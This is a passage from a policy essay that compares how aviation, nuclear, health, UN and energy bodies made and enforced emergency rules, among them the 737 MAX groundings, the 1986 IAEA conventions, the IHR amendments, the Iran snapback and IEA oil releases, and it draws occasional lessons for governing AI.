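By the end of 12 March airlines had already parked about 250 of them, roughly two-thirds of the world's fleet.

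A directive that covers only aircraft on an authority's own register would have let foreign airlines keep flying the MAX into Europe. EASA therefore issued a second order, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), which barred foreign airlines from flying the MAX commercially into, within or out of the territory covered by the EU treaties.

The United States covered both groups in a single emergency order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again, and an airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. The FAA issued an order of prohibition rather than an airworthiness directive, probably because a directive usually specifies a fix and none existed yet.

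### Why the state of design moved last

Elwell (2019), in *The State of Airline Safety*, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had not grounded the MAX earlier because its review of safety data from American operators and pilots had found nothing to support doing so. On 13 March investigators found new evidence in the wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after takeoff. Together with refined satellite tracking, it showed similarities between the two crashes. Elwell later argued that the American and Canadian authorities may have acted last but were the first to act "with data", according to Roll Call's *FAA administrator defends decisions on Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). He added that officials in other countries had called the FAA after grounding the MAX to ask what it knew.

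The American safety record was weak evidence, however. The United States had 74 of the 387 aircraft. If those 74 had been as dangerous as the others and had flown as much, there would still have been roughly a two-in-three chance of both crashes happening to foreign airlines.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had also recommended grounding the aircraft sooner, while the investigation was under way. One had made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, and an official said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. If that risk was constant, each day of normal flying carried roughly a one-in-200 chance of another crash. The engineer did not finish the estimate, and managers did not review it, because they lacked detailed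 flight data.

Journalists disagreed about what the report meant. The Associated Press headlined its story *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023), while AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* said the FAA had delayed to get better data rather than overriding internal recommendations. Both are partly right, since some engineers did recommend a grounding and managers chose to wait for data. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process, and recommended that it document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet.

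The authorities disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. EASA suspended flights because, it wrote, it could not exclude a similar cause, while the FAA wanted positive evidence of a link. EASA's standard suits an emergency better, because a few days of cancelled flights do far less harm than another crash. The FAA's standard makes more sense for routine decisions, where regulators would otherwise ground aircraft after every unexplained accident.

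The FAA also had more at stake than most regulators, because it had certified the MAX and a grounding would cast doubt on its own work as well as on a major American exporter. Boeing's chief executive had also assured Trump by telephone that the aircraft was safe. There is no direct evidence that any of this caused the delay. China's motives may not have been purely technical either, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States, but its order grounded its own airlines' planes, which made up about a quarter of the world's MAX fleet.

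A later case suggests that evidence mattered a great deal. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, before any other major regulator. The aircraft had landed safely in the United States, and the hole in its side was plain to see. The criticism of 2019 had probably also made the FAA more willing to act. In an AI emergency, the government that hosts the developer would, like the state of design, have the best access to the facts and the most to lose by acting on them.

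### Letting the aircraft fly again

Aviation authorities worldwide took eight days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and they didn't need Boeing's files to do it. Returning the aircraft to service took years, and every authority needed those files to decide whether the repair worked.

The evidence was initially split among several parties. On 20 March 2019 the FAA told other authorities, in an updated *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), that Ethiopia held the flight recorder data, which the FAA considered critical for returning the aircraft to service. The FAA held the certification records, and Boeing was still developing the new software.

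Regulators shared some of the work. Experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's, joined a review of how the FAA had certified the flight control system. Elwell told a House subcommittee that the FAA did not have to wait for this review before returning the aircraft to service (*Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). The authorities of the United States, Brazil, Canada and Europe also tested the proposed pilot training together, finishing in September 2020, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

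The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, 616 days after issuing it. The same day, it issued an airworthiness directive requiring airlines to modify each aircraft before it flew again. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that the directive would replace the emergency order for existing American aircraft once published.

The other authorities made their own decisions:

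| Authority | Grounded | Allowed flights again | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | 22 months |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 22 months |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | 33 months |

EASA ran its own test flights. EASA and Canada let pilots silence a stall warning that had distracted the crews in both accidents, but the FAA did not. China approved the repairs in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume regular passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023, nearly four years after they stopped.

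The delays show that the FAA lost some of the trust of other authorities by acting last. Before 2019 many of them largely accepted its judgment on American aircraft, but afterwards the main ones checked for themselves. An airline with international routes also gained little from one country's approval until the countries it flew to approved the aircraft too.

### Significant safety concerns

ICAO can warn states about danger, but its warnings concern governments rather than aircraft. Since 1999 it has audited how well states oversee their aviation industries. It can issue a "significant safety concern" if auditors find that a state lets an airline or other firm keep a licence without meeting the minimum standards, and that this creates an immediate risk to international aviation.

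ICAO first tells the state concerned, which has a short time to respond or fix the problem. If the answer is unsatisfactory, ICAO informs all its members, and it makes the concern public if it remains unresolved. The notice gives other governments an authoritative reason to restrict flights, though it does not itself ground any aircraft. Without it, they might hesitate for fear of offending the state or inviting retaliation.

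ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how its regulator certified airlines. Japan, South Korea and China began restricting new Thai flights in March, before ICAO published its safety concern on 18 June. In December the FAA lowered Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand created a new regulator and put its international airlines through certification again. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, 27 months after publishing it.

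This process is too slow to stop a particular dangerous flight. It is useful because it gets a government to repair its own oversight, which no foreign regulator could do for it.

### Why states comply

The strongest incentive to comply is access to other countries' airspace. Under the Chicago Convention, a scheduled international airline needs the permission of each country it flies to or over. When EASA closed European airspace to the MAX, foreign airlines could not fly it on European routes even if it was still legal at home. The convention also requires all member states to bar an airline that defies a final ruling in a dispute before the ICAO Council, as Legalblog.ie's *The ICAO* describes, but such disputes take too long for this penalty to help in an emergency, often years.

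Under Article 33 of the convention, a country must accept another's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. This gives states a reason to keep their standards up, but it also limits how far a state can go alone. In 1979, after a DC-10 crash in Chicago killed 273 people, the FAA grounded the type and kept foreign DC-10s out of the United States even after European authorities had cleared theirs to fly. A US appeals court later ruled the ban on foreign aircraft unlawful because the FAA had not shown that the other countries' standards fell below the minimum. Airlines could have made the same argument against the airspace bans of 2019, but so many authorities had acted that an airline would have gained little by winning.

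Insurers and leasing companies add commercial pressure. Insurance policies usually require the aircraft to be airworthy, so an airline that ignores a directive risks flying uninsured. Leasing companies own about half of the world's airliners, and their contracts normally require both insurance and a valid airworthiness certificate. An airline may therefore have to ground an aircraft even if its own government is reluctant to act.

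These pressures work badly on a state that has already lost its access abroad. In March 2022, after Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Bermuda suspended the certificates of more than 700 aircraft that Russian airlines had leased from foreign owners, because it could no longer check that they were safe. Insurers withdrew cover. Russia put hundreds of the aircraft on its own register and kept flying them, mostly at home and to countries that would still admit them, even after ICAO issued a significant safety concern that June.

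## Writing binding rules in a hurry

ICAO can restrict a cargo within weeks because governments accepted the underlying duty years earlier. Where no such duty exists, governments have to write one. Under pressure, they have tried a narrow treaty, a rule that binds every state that does not opt out, and a broad treaty negotiated by consensus. The fastest of these efforts took six months, and the broad treaty is still unfinished.

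### The nuclear conventions of 1986

On 21 May 1986, 25 days after the explosion at Chernobyl, the IAEA's Board called a meeting of government experts to draft agreements on early notification and on assistance. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). A special session of the General Conference adopted them on 26 September, 153 days after the accident. The Early Notification Convention entered into force on 27 October, 184 days after the accident, and the Assistance Convention on 26 February 1987, 306 days after it.

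The experts could finish in four weeks partly because much of the drafting had already been done. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces this work back to a 1963 assistance agreement among the Nordic countries and to model agreements that the IAEA circulated in 1967. The IAEA had also published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, and its staff prepared working drafts for the meeting. The United States had proposed agreements of this kind in 1981, but its expert told the meeting that governments had not been ready for them until the previous few months. Chernobyl created the political will that had been missing.

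The Option Space, a newsletter that has studied past disasters for lessons about AI, stresses that the IAEA already existed in 1986. The Soviet Union was a member, and might not have attended a conference called by Western governments. The newsletter contrasts Chernobyl with Fukushima, which had the same severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan. The IAEA also existed in 2011, so its existence cannot explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap. The remaining issue was the safety of each country's own reactors, which governments guard more closely. Switzerland later proposed stricter binding goals for reactor design, but a 2015 conference adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

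The two 1986 conventions imposed narrow duties. A state had to warn others of an accident and could ask for help, but it did not have to admit inspectors or change how it ran its reactors. States could also opt out of compulsory dispute settlement and, under the Assistance Convention, the articles on legal immunities and compensation. Several experts welcomed the fact that neither convention required more money for the IAEA. *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* (Cameron, 2009) concludes that governments were determined to keep national control over nuclear matters.

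The main dispute was over whether to cover nuclear weapons. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain wanted states to report any nuclear accident that could affect another country, whatever its source. The United States refused on national security grounds, and one other nuclear power, apparently Britain, supported it. Until the day before the meeting ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one.

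On the last day the Dutch chairman, Ambassador van Gorkom, presented a new article under which states "may" report accidents that the convention does not cover. The United States accepted it. Iran had threatened to block the text, and Spain had said it would not join a convention without its proposals, but both gave way. India's expert complained of "congenital defects" and Italy's said he could not join a consensus on the convention's scope, but neither stopped the meeting from approving the text.

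To reach agreement in four weeks, the experts also left out or postponed several other matters:

- A clear trigger. Switzerland wanted the duty to report to begin whenever a state took measures to protect its own population. The final text depends instead on "radiological safety significance", a phrase that Canada, Portugal and Austria wanted defined more clearly.
- Reports from affected countries. Argentina's expert said the meeting had dropped an article requiring countries that measured fallout to send their readings to the IAEA, because two sources might report on the same accident. The United States preferred to give the responsibility to one state only.
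- Liability. The conventions do not settle who pays for the damage. Luxembourg, which has a large French nuclear plant near its border, objected that a state that caused an accident could charge its victims for helping them. By August 1987 it had signed the notification convention but not the one on assistance. A joint protocol of 1988, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) describes, linked two existing treaties on nuclear liability. The Soviet Union had joined neither.

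The rules on entry into force also saved time. Each convention needed the consent of only three states, and a signature alone could count as consent. The IAEA arranged for delegates with the necessary powers to sign in Vienna as soon as the session adopted the texts, according to its *Action by States Following the Adoption of Conventions* (1986). Argentina's expert called the low number of states required a worrying sign of the interests behind the conventions.

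The figure of 184 days also looks better than it is, because a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. The Soviet Union did not ratify the notification convention until December 1986, and the United States followed in September 1988, more than two years after the accident. Article 13 lets a state apply the convention provisionally in the meantime, but does not require it to.

### How ICAO adopts an annex

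An opt-out rule binds every state that does not reject it by a deadline, a method lawyers call tacit acceptance. It removes the slowest part of treaty-making, which is waiting for each parliament or cabinet to ratify.

The Chicago Convention of 1944 contains an early version. Article 37 lets ICAO adopt international standards, which it publishes as annexes to the convention. Articles 38 and 90 set out how an amendment to an annex takes effect:

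1. ICAO's experts draft the amendment, and ICAO asks states for comments.
2. The Council adopts it by a two-thirds majority.
3. ICAO sends it to all member states. It takes effect within three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of states register their disapproval. That would now take 97 states.
4. A state that does not intend to change its own rules must tell ICAO within 60 days of the adoption. ICAO then informs the others.

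A state can therefore depart from a standard without leaving ICAO or blocking it for other states. One exception is the high seas, where the rules of the air in Annex 2 apply to everyone.

ICAO estimates that a new standard takes about two years on average from first proposal to application. The process can go faster when governments agree on the danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, ICAO's Council adopted stricter security standards within 87 days, and they applied from 1 July 2002. But after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, the Council took 20 months to adopt a standard requiring airlines to track their aircraft at least every 15 minutes over the oceans. Airlines had until November 2018 to comply, more than four and a half years after the loss.

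Opting out of a safety standard can make it harder for a country's aircraft to fly abroad. Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Chicago Convention, if an aircraft falls short of an ICAO standard on airworthiness, its certificate must record the failure. The aircraft may then fly abroad only with the permission of each country it enters.

Under tacit acceptance, a government's silence makes a rule formally binding, but it does not show that the government has read the rule or can apply it. ICAO's audits have often found states that neither met a standard nor reported the difference.

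### The 2024 health amendments

Article 21 of the WHO Constitution allows the Health Assembly to adopt regulations by simple majority on a short list of subjects, including quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease. Under Article 22, each member then has until the deadline in the WHO's notice to reject the regulations or enter a reservation.

In 2022 the Assembly cut the time before an amendment to the IHR takes effect from 24 months to 12, and the time for rejecting one from 18 months to 10. The United States had proposed a faster timetable. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia opted out of the change, so the longer periods still apply to them.

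The first use of the shorter timetable went as follows:

- November 2022. A working group of member states began discussing more than 300 proposed changes to the regulations.
- 1 June 2024. The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus.
- 19 September 2024. The WHO sent states the formal notice, which started the clock.
- 18 July 2025. The United States rejected the amendments, one day before the deadline.
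- 19 September 2025. The amendments took effect for most states, 475 days after their adoption.

The WHO took 110 of the 475 days to send the notice, and the regulations required the other 365. An organisation could save more than three months by preparing the notice before the vote, without giving governments less time.

The American secretaries of state and health, Marco Rubio and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., objected that the amendments were vague and could let the WHO influence American health policy. The amendments do not make the WHO's advice binding, but some of the new duties are broad, such as the duty to cooperate on access to health products. The United States had already given notice that it would leave the WHO, but it would still have been a member in September 2025, so under Article 22 the amendments would have bound it if it had not responded. Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments.

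Rejecting the amendments would, by itself, have left the United States bound by the earlier version of the regulations. But the United States also left the WHO, effective January 2026 by its own account, which made its position less clear. The regulations let non-members join but have no rule for members that leave. Other governments can no longer be sure that the United States accepts even the old duty to report an outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it.

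The departure also changed the negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement. Governing Pandemics (2025), a project that follows the talks, noted that American delegates were absent from a session in early 2025 for the first time. Some observers thought their absence, along with urgency over cuts to health funding, had helped make the remaining delegations more constructive. If they are right, the departure of a powerful country with different aims made agreement easier. But the resulting text will not bind that country, which is home to several of the largest vaccine makers.

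### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Health Assembly decided in December 2021 to negotiate a new agreement on pandemics and adopted it on 20 May 2025. The day before, a committee had approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Governments reached agreement by postponing the hardest question, which was how countries should share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and what they should get in return. They left it to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), to be negotiated later.

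Under Article 12 of the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to supply the WHO with 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 states must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

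The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. It also allowed for a special session in late 2026 if they finished sooner, which negotiators considered unlikely, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026). Talks in July and September and a ninth meeting in November did not produce an agreement. At the end of the November meeting, the negotiators recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

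The central dispute is whether a company must sign a binding contract before it gets access to a pathogen or its genetic sequence. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mainly from the Africa Group and the cross-regional Group for Equity, proposed standard contracts with enforceable obligations from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected to imposing the same terms on every user from the earliest stage of research, arguing that this would slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to avoid the system.

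The difference between the Africa Group's and the EU's proposals is clearest for a company that wants a new virus's sequence to design a vaccine. Under the Africa Group's "federated" system, the country or region that supplied the data would keep control of it. The company would have to accept the supplier's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The EU's "hybrid" system would keep existing laboratories and databases, connect them through common rules and offer different kinds of access. Buder found that the proposals have much in common, including legally binding contracts, a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, and permanent identifiers for tracing samples and sequences.

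The quarrel is older than COVID-19. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the WHO, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO members took four years to agree on a separate arrangement for influenza, in which manufacturers sign contracts with the WHO. In November 2026 Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean countries, similarly argued that countries would share quickly "when they can see what comes back".

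James Love, who runs an advocacy group on access to medicines, agrees that companies should share the benefits but doubts that controlling access to pathogens would make them do so. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), a briefing for the negotiators, he argues that a company can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere, and that tracking who used which sequence may be impractical. He would instead impose the obligations when governments authorise or buy a product, because a manufacturer cannot avoid that step.

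The release of the coronavirus genome in January 2020 supports Love on the first point, because laboratories abroad could then use it without asking China. But his alternative relies on the governments with the largest markets to use their power to benefit other countries. Many developing countries remember that rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and they have little reason to trust those governments without a contract.

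A severe Ebola epidemic in the DRC overlapped with the 2026 annex talks but did not hurry the negotiators. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that after the September meeting some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Tedros told the November meeting that it did not need to "design a perfect system for all time". The governments that want contracts may see more risk in signing a weak annex than in waiting, because by signing they would permanently give up their main bargaining advantage.

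### The price of speed

The table counts from the event that prompted each rule. For the two health texts, it uses the declaration of the COVID-19 emergency.

| Rule | Event | Adopted | Took effect | Event to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 184 days |
| Assistance Convention | 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 | 306 days |
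| ICAO security standards | 11 September 2001 | 7 December 2001 | 1 July 2002 | 293 days |
| ICAO aircraft tracking | 8 March 2014 | November 2015 | November 2018 | 4 years 8 months |
| IHR amendments | 30 January 2020 | 1 June 2024 | 19 September 2025 | 5 years 7 months |
| Pandemic Agreement | 30 January 2020 | 20 May 2025 | Not yet open for signature | 6 years 10 months so far |

An opt-out rule saves time only after governments have agreed on a text. Most of the five and a half years that the IHR amendments took came before the vote, partly because members spent months looking for a consensus that the WHO Constitution does not require.

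Opt-out rules can be adopted quickly because a government that knows it can reject a rule has less reason to block its adoption. But the states with the most at stake are also the most likely to opt out. The United States rejected the IHR amendments in 2025 with almost no immediate consequences, because no other country penalises a state for rejecting them. In aviation, by contrast, a state that rejects a safety standard may lose access to foreign airspace.

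The 1986 conventions dealt with the same problem differently. Their drafters kept the nuclear powers in by writing an exemption into the notification convention itself, which made reporting weapons accidents voluntary. That was probably better than losing those states altogether, because they also had many of the world's civil reactors, which the convention does cover.

Governments can also require the most important states to join before a rule takes effect, but that gives each of those states a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states. It is still not in force 30 years later because several of them, including the United States, have not ratified it. The choice between an opt-out rule and required consent would be especially hard for AI, because only a few countries are home to frontier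 developers. If one of them rejected an opt-out rule, many of the most capable models would fall outside it, but if the rule needed that country's consent, it might never take effect.

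## Where a veto blocks emergency action, and rules that reverse the default

A proposal that needs every member's consent can easily fail, even in a very cooperative group. If each member independently consents with probability 0.98, the chance that all n members consent is 0.98^n.

| Who must agree | Probability |
|---|---|
| All five permanent members of the UN Security Council | 0.90 |
| All 36 members of the ICAO Council, as it was until 2026 | 0.48 |
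| All 194 members of the WHO, counting the United States | 0.02 |
| Any 24 of the 36 ICAO Council members (two-thirds) | Almost 1 |

The two-thirds vote fails only if 13 or more members refuse at once, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion. For 194 states to have a 90% chance of unanimity, each state could object to no more than about one proposal in 1,800.

The same arithmetic applies to delay. If each of 194 governments has a 98% chance of sending its delegates instructions within a day, the chance that all of them do is also 2%. Some bodies deal with slow replies through a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline, so every member still has a veto. The UN General Assembly used such a procedure in spring 2020, when delegates could not meet. On 2 April it adopted a resolution on solidarity against COVID-19, but a competing Russian draft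 failed because several governments objected.

Governments do not decide independently, because they belong to alliances and react to the same news. Their objections tend to come together or not at all. If all 194 always decided alike, they would unanimously agree 98% of the time. The arithmetic therefore understates the chance of unanimity when a danger frightens everyone, as Chernobyl did. It also overstates the chance of winning a two-thirds vote, because 13 states that share an interest can agree to block one.

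One determined objector matters more than the number of members. If each of the five permanent members would consent with probability 0.98, the chance of agreement is 0.90. If one member's probability is instead 0.10, the chance falls to 0.09, far lower than for a council of 36 well-disposed states. Making a body smaller therefore helps little if the likely objector, often the state where the emergency began, keeps its seat.

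### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has 15 members. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. An abstention does not count as a veto.

On 23 March 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries at war could deal with COVID-19. France and Tunisia drafted a resolution to support him. China wanted the text to mention the WHO, whose funding President Trump had just suspended, and the United States refused. In May the drafters tried a vaguer reference to specialised health agencies, which the United States also rejected. The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2532, with no mention of the WHO, on 1 July, 100 days after the appeal.

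The threat of a veto kept the draft from a vote. Because neither government actually cast a veto, the UN's list of vetoes does not include this delay. Meanwhile, some of the armed groups that had answered the appeal went back to fighting. Colombia's ELN guerrillas, for example, had declared a ceasefire for April only and did not renew it.

The Council acted much faster on Ebola. On 18 September 2014, 41 days after the WHO declared an emergency, it unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security. More than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution. The affected governments wanted help, and no permanent member expected to take the blame for the outbreak.

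The resolution called on governments to lift general travel restrictions on the affected countries, but the unanimous vote did not ensure that states complied. Australia, then an elected member of the Council, voted for the resolution and suspended visas only weeks later.

### Uniting for Peace

Under its "Uniting for Peace" resolution of November 1950, the General Assembly can take up a matter when a veto prevents the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. An emergency session can open within 24 hours at the request of any nine Council members or a majority of all UN members. The Council's request counts as procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

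The procedure is fast. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. The Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly two days later, and on 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia ignored the demand, which was legally only a recommendation.

During the Suez crisis of 1956, after British and French vetoes, the Assembly created the first UN peacekeeping force. The troops entered with Egypt's consent and left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew it. The Assembly can also discuss a technical danger in its ordinary sessions, so Uniting for Peace would mainly let it meet sooner.

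### Snapback

Under a reversed default, action follows automatically unless enough members vote to stop it. Unlike an opt-out rule, which lets each state exempt itself, a reversed default still binds states that lose the vote.

The Security Council wrote one into the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and the Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without facing a Russian or Chinese veto. The clause is in paragraphs 11 and 12 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* and works as follows:

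1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, its earlier sanctions resolutions apply again once the 30 days are over.

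A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can therefore veto the resolution that would keep them lifted. Russia and China accepted this in advance when they voted for the text, which the Council adopted unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. South Korea, as Council president, put forward the required resolution to continue sanctions relief. On 19 September it received four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months failed by the same margin (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay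 Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, 30 days after the notification.

Under the ordinary rules, the same division of votes would probably have led to no new sanctions. Even if all nine opponents of sanctions relief had voted for new sanctions, a veto by Russia or China would have blocked them.

Notification by the three European governments was enough to start the process, and the Council did not have to find that Iran had broken the deal. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* says the Council made that finding. Britain's representative argued that the resolution required only the notification, while Russia's said there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for the process. A document circulated by the United Nations (2025) objected that the process should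 have started earlier, with one participant referring another's failure to meet its commitments.

An earlier attempt had failed over the same question of who may trigger snapback. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. It argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it a "fixed right" to do so, according to United Nations (2020). Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed. The Council's presidents declined to proceed, and most governments ignored the American announcement that the sanctions were back.

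In 2025 the deadline also gave the Europeans bargaining power. They offered to extend it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran reached its agreement with the IAEA in Cairo 12 days after the notification, probably hoping to avoid the sanctions, but the Europeans did not think it had done enough. After the sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend that agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

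Russia and China say the sanctions did not lawfully return, and no vote can make them search ships or freeze assets. The committees that supervise UN sanctions work by consensus, so members that reject the sanctions can also obstruct monitoring.

The default also determines how hard a measure is to end. Comprehensive UN sanctions on Iraq, which began in 1990, had no end date, and the United States and Britain could veto any attempt to lift them. They lasted until 2003 and did great harm to civilians. The Council later began to give many sanctions measures an expiry date, so any permanent member could end them by vetoing renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed at the end of April. The restored sanctions on Iran have no expiry date, so any permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing their removal.

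Resolution 2231 contained a second reversed default, for exports of nuclear-related goods to Iran. A group of the deal's participants reviewed each proposed sale and made a recommendation. The recommendation counted as approved by the Council after five working days unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it, according to the UN Security Council (2016). This stopped a permanent member from holding up a sale in the Council, but the participants still had to agree on the recommendation.

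### Sharing oil

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the IAEA, is a Paris-based group of 32 mostly oil-importing countries. It was founded in 1974, after Arab producers cut output and embargoed several Western states. Members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports.

The founding treaty reverses the default for severe shortages. Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* is the text as amended in February 2022. If the group loses at least 7% of its normal oil supply, measured against consumption, each member must cut its own consumption by 7% and share the available oil under a formula. At 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. A single country that loses more than 7% can also claim oil from the others. Under Article 19, the procedure has fixed deadlines:

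1. The agency's secretariat finds that a shortage of this size has occurred or is likely, and reports the finding immediately.
2. Within 48 hours a committee of senior officials from all the members meets to check the data. It has another 48 hours to report to the Governing Board, where every member has a seat.
3. The Board must meet within 48 hours of receiving the report.
4. The finding is confirmed unless the Board votes by a special majority, within a further 48 hours, to stop, limit or delay the measures.
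5. Members must carry out the measures within 15 days of confirmation.

The longest possible interval from finding to confirmation is eight days, and from finding to action 23 days.

The votes to stop the process are hard to assemble. Each of the 30 countries in the treaty's voting table has three general votes, plus additional votes based on its oil consumption. Stopping a group-wide response takes 60% of all votes and 68 of the 90 general votes, which requires at least 23 countries. The United States has 45 of the 190 total votes and cannot stop the process alone. When only one country is short of oil, at least 27 countries must vote to stop the sharing, so the country in need can protect its claim with the support of three others.

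The drafters also planned for a secretariat that failed to act. Any member may ask for a finding. If the secretariat has not made one within 72 hours, the member can take the matter to the committee and then to the Board, which can activate the measures by an ordinary majority. The default is also reversed for ending the measures, which lapse when the secretariat finds that the shortage has eased, unless a special majority votes to keep them.

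Members have hardly tested any of this in a real emergency. According to Paterson and Fleming (2021), in *The International Energy Agency*, no disruption had yet reached the 7% trigger. During the oil crisis of 1979 to 1981, smaller losses seriously strained several countries' economies. The US government's audit office, GAO, found data errors in the sharing system, which can make a numerical trigger unreliable, and no full procedure for settling disputes over the price of shared oil.

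In 1984 the Governing Board adopted a more flexible procedure for disruptions of any size that could cause severe economic damage. It has neither the 7% threshold nor the automatic start. The Board meets, considers the market and agrees on what to do. *Responding to major supply disruptions* (Kearney, 2014) describes a later version in which members count as consenting if they "agree or do not object" by a deadline set by the secretariat. In exercises they usually have 24 hours to reply. This is a silence procedure rather than a reversed default, because a government can block action without persuading 22 others.

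The agency's stock releases have depended on this kind of agreement, and the first one took months. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. In October the IEA declined to recommend a release. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) complained that the 7% trigger had always seemed arbitrary and doubted that Japan and Germany would share oil if asked. Members released stocks on 17 January 1991, 168 days after the invasion, when the American-led bombing of Iraq began. They acted faster in later crises, releasing stocks after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, during the Libyan civil war in 2011 and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

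The sixth and largest release was in 2026, after the war with Iran that began on 28 February cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than 10% of their earlier level. About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the strait in 2025. The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, called an extraordinary meeting of members on 10 March, and the next day all 32 agreed to release 400 million barrels, according to IEA (2026).

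The shock may well have been large enough to meet the treaty's trigger of 7 per cent of members' consumption, or roughly 3 million barrels a day, although much of the lost oil would have gone to non-members such as China and India. The agency's announcement mentions a unanimous agreement but no finding under Article 19. Governments probably preferred a release because it put more oil on the market without forcing anyone to ration fuel or hand over imports.

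Unanimity came quickly in March because the members' interests were aligned. High prices hurt nearly all of them, each had stocks ready, and each could choose when to deliver. If each member had decided independently, with a 98% chance of consenting, they would have agreed unanimously only about half the time.

Delivery was slower than the decision:

- Mid-March: members in Asia and Oceania were to make oil available immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas from the end of the month, according to an IEA (2026) update.
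- End of July: releases had reached 300 million barrels. Government stock draws had fallen from 2.5 million barrels a day in May to 750,000 in July, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA*.
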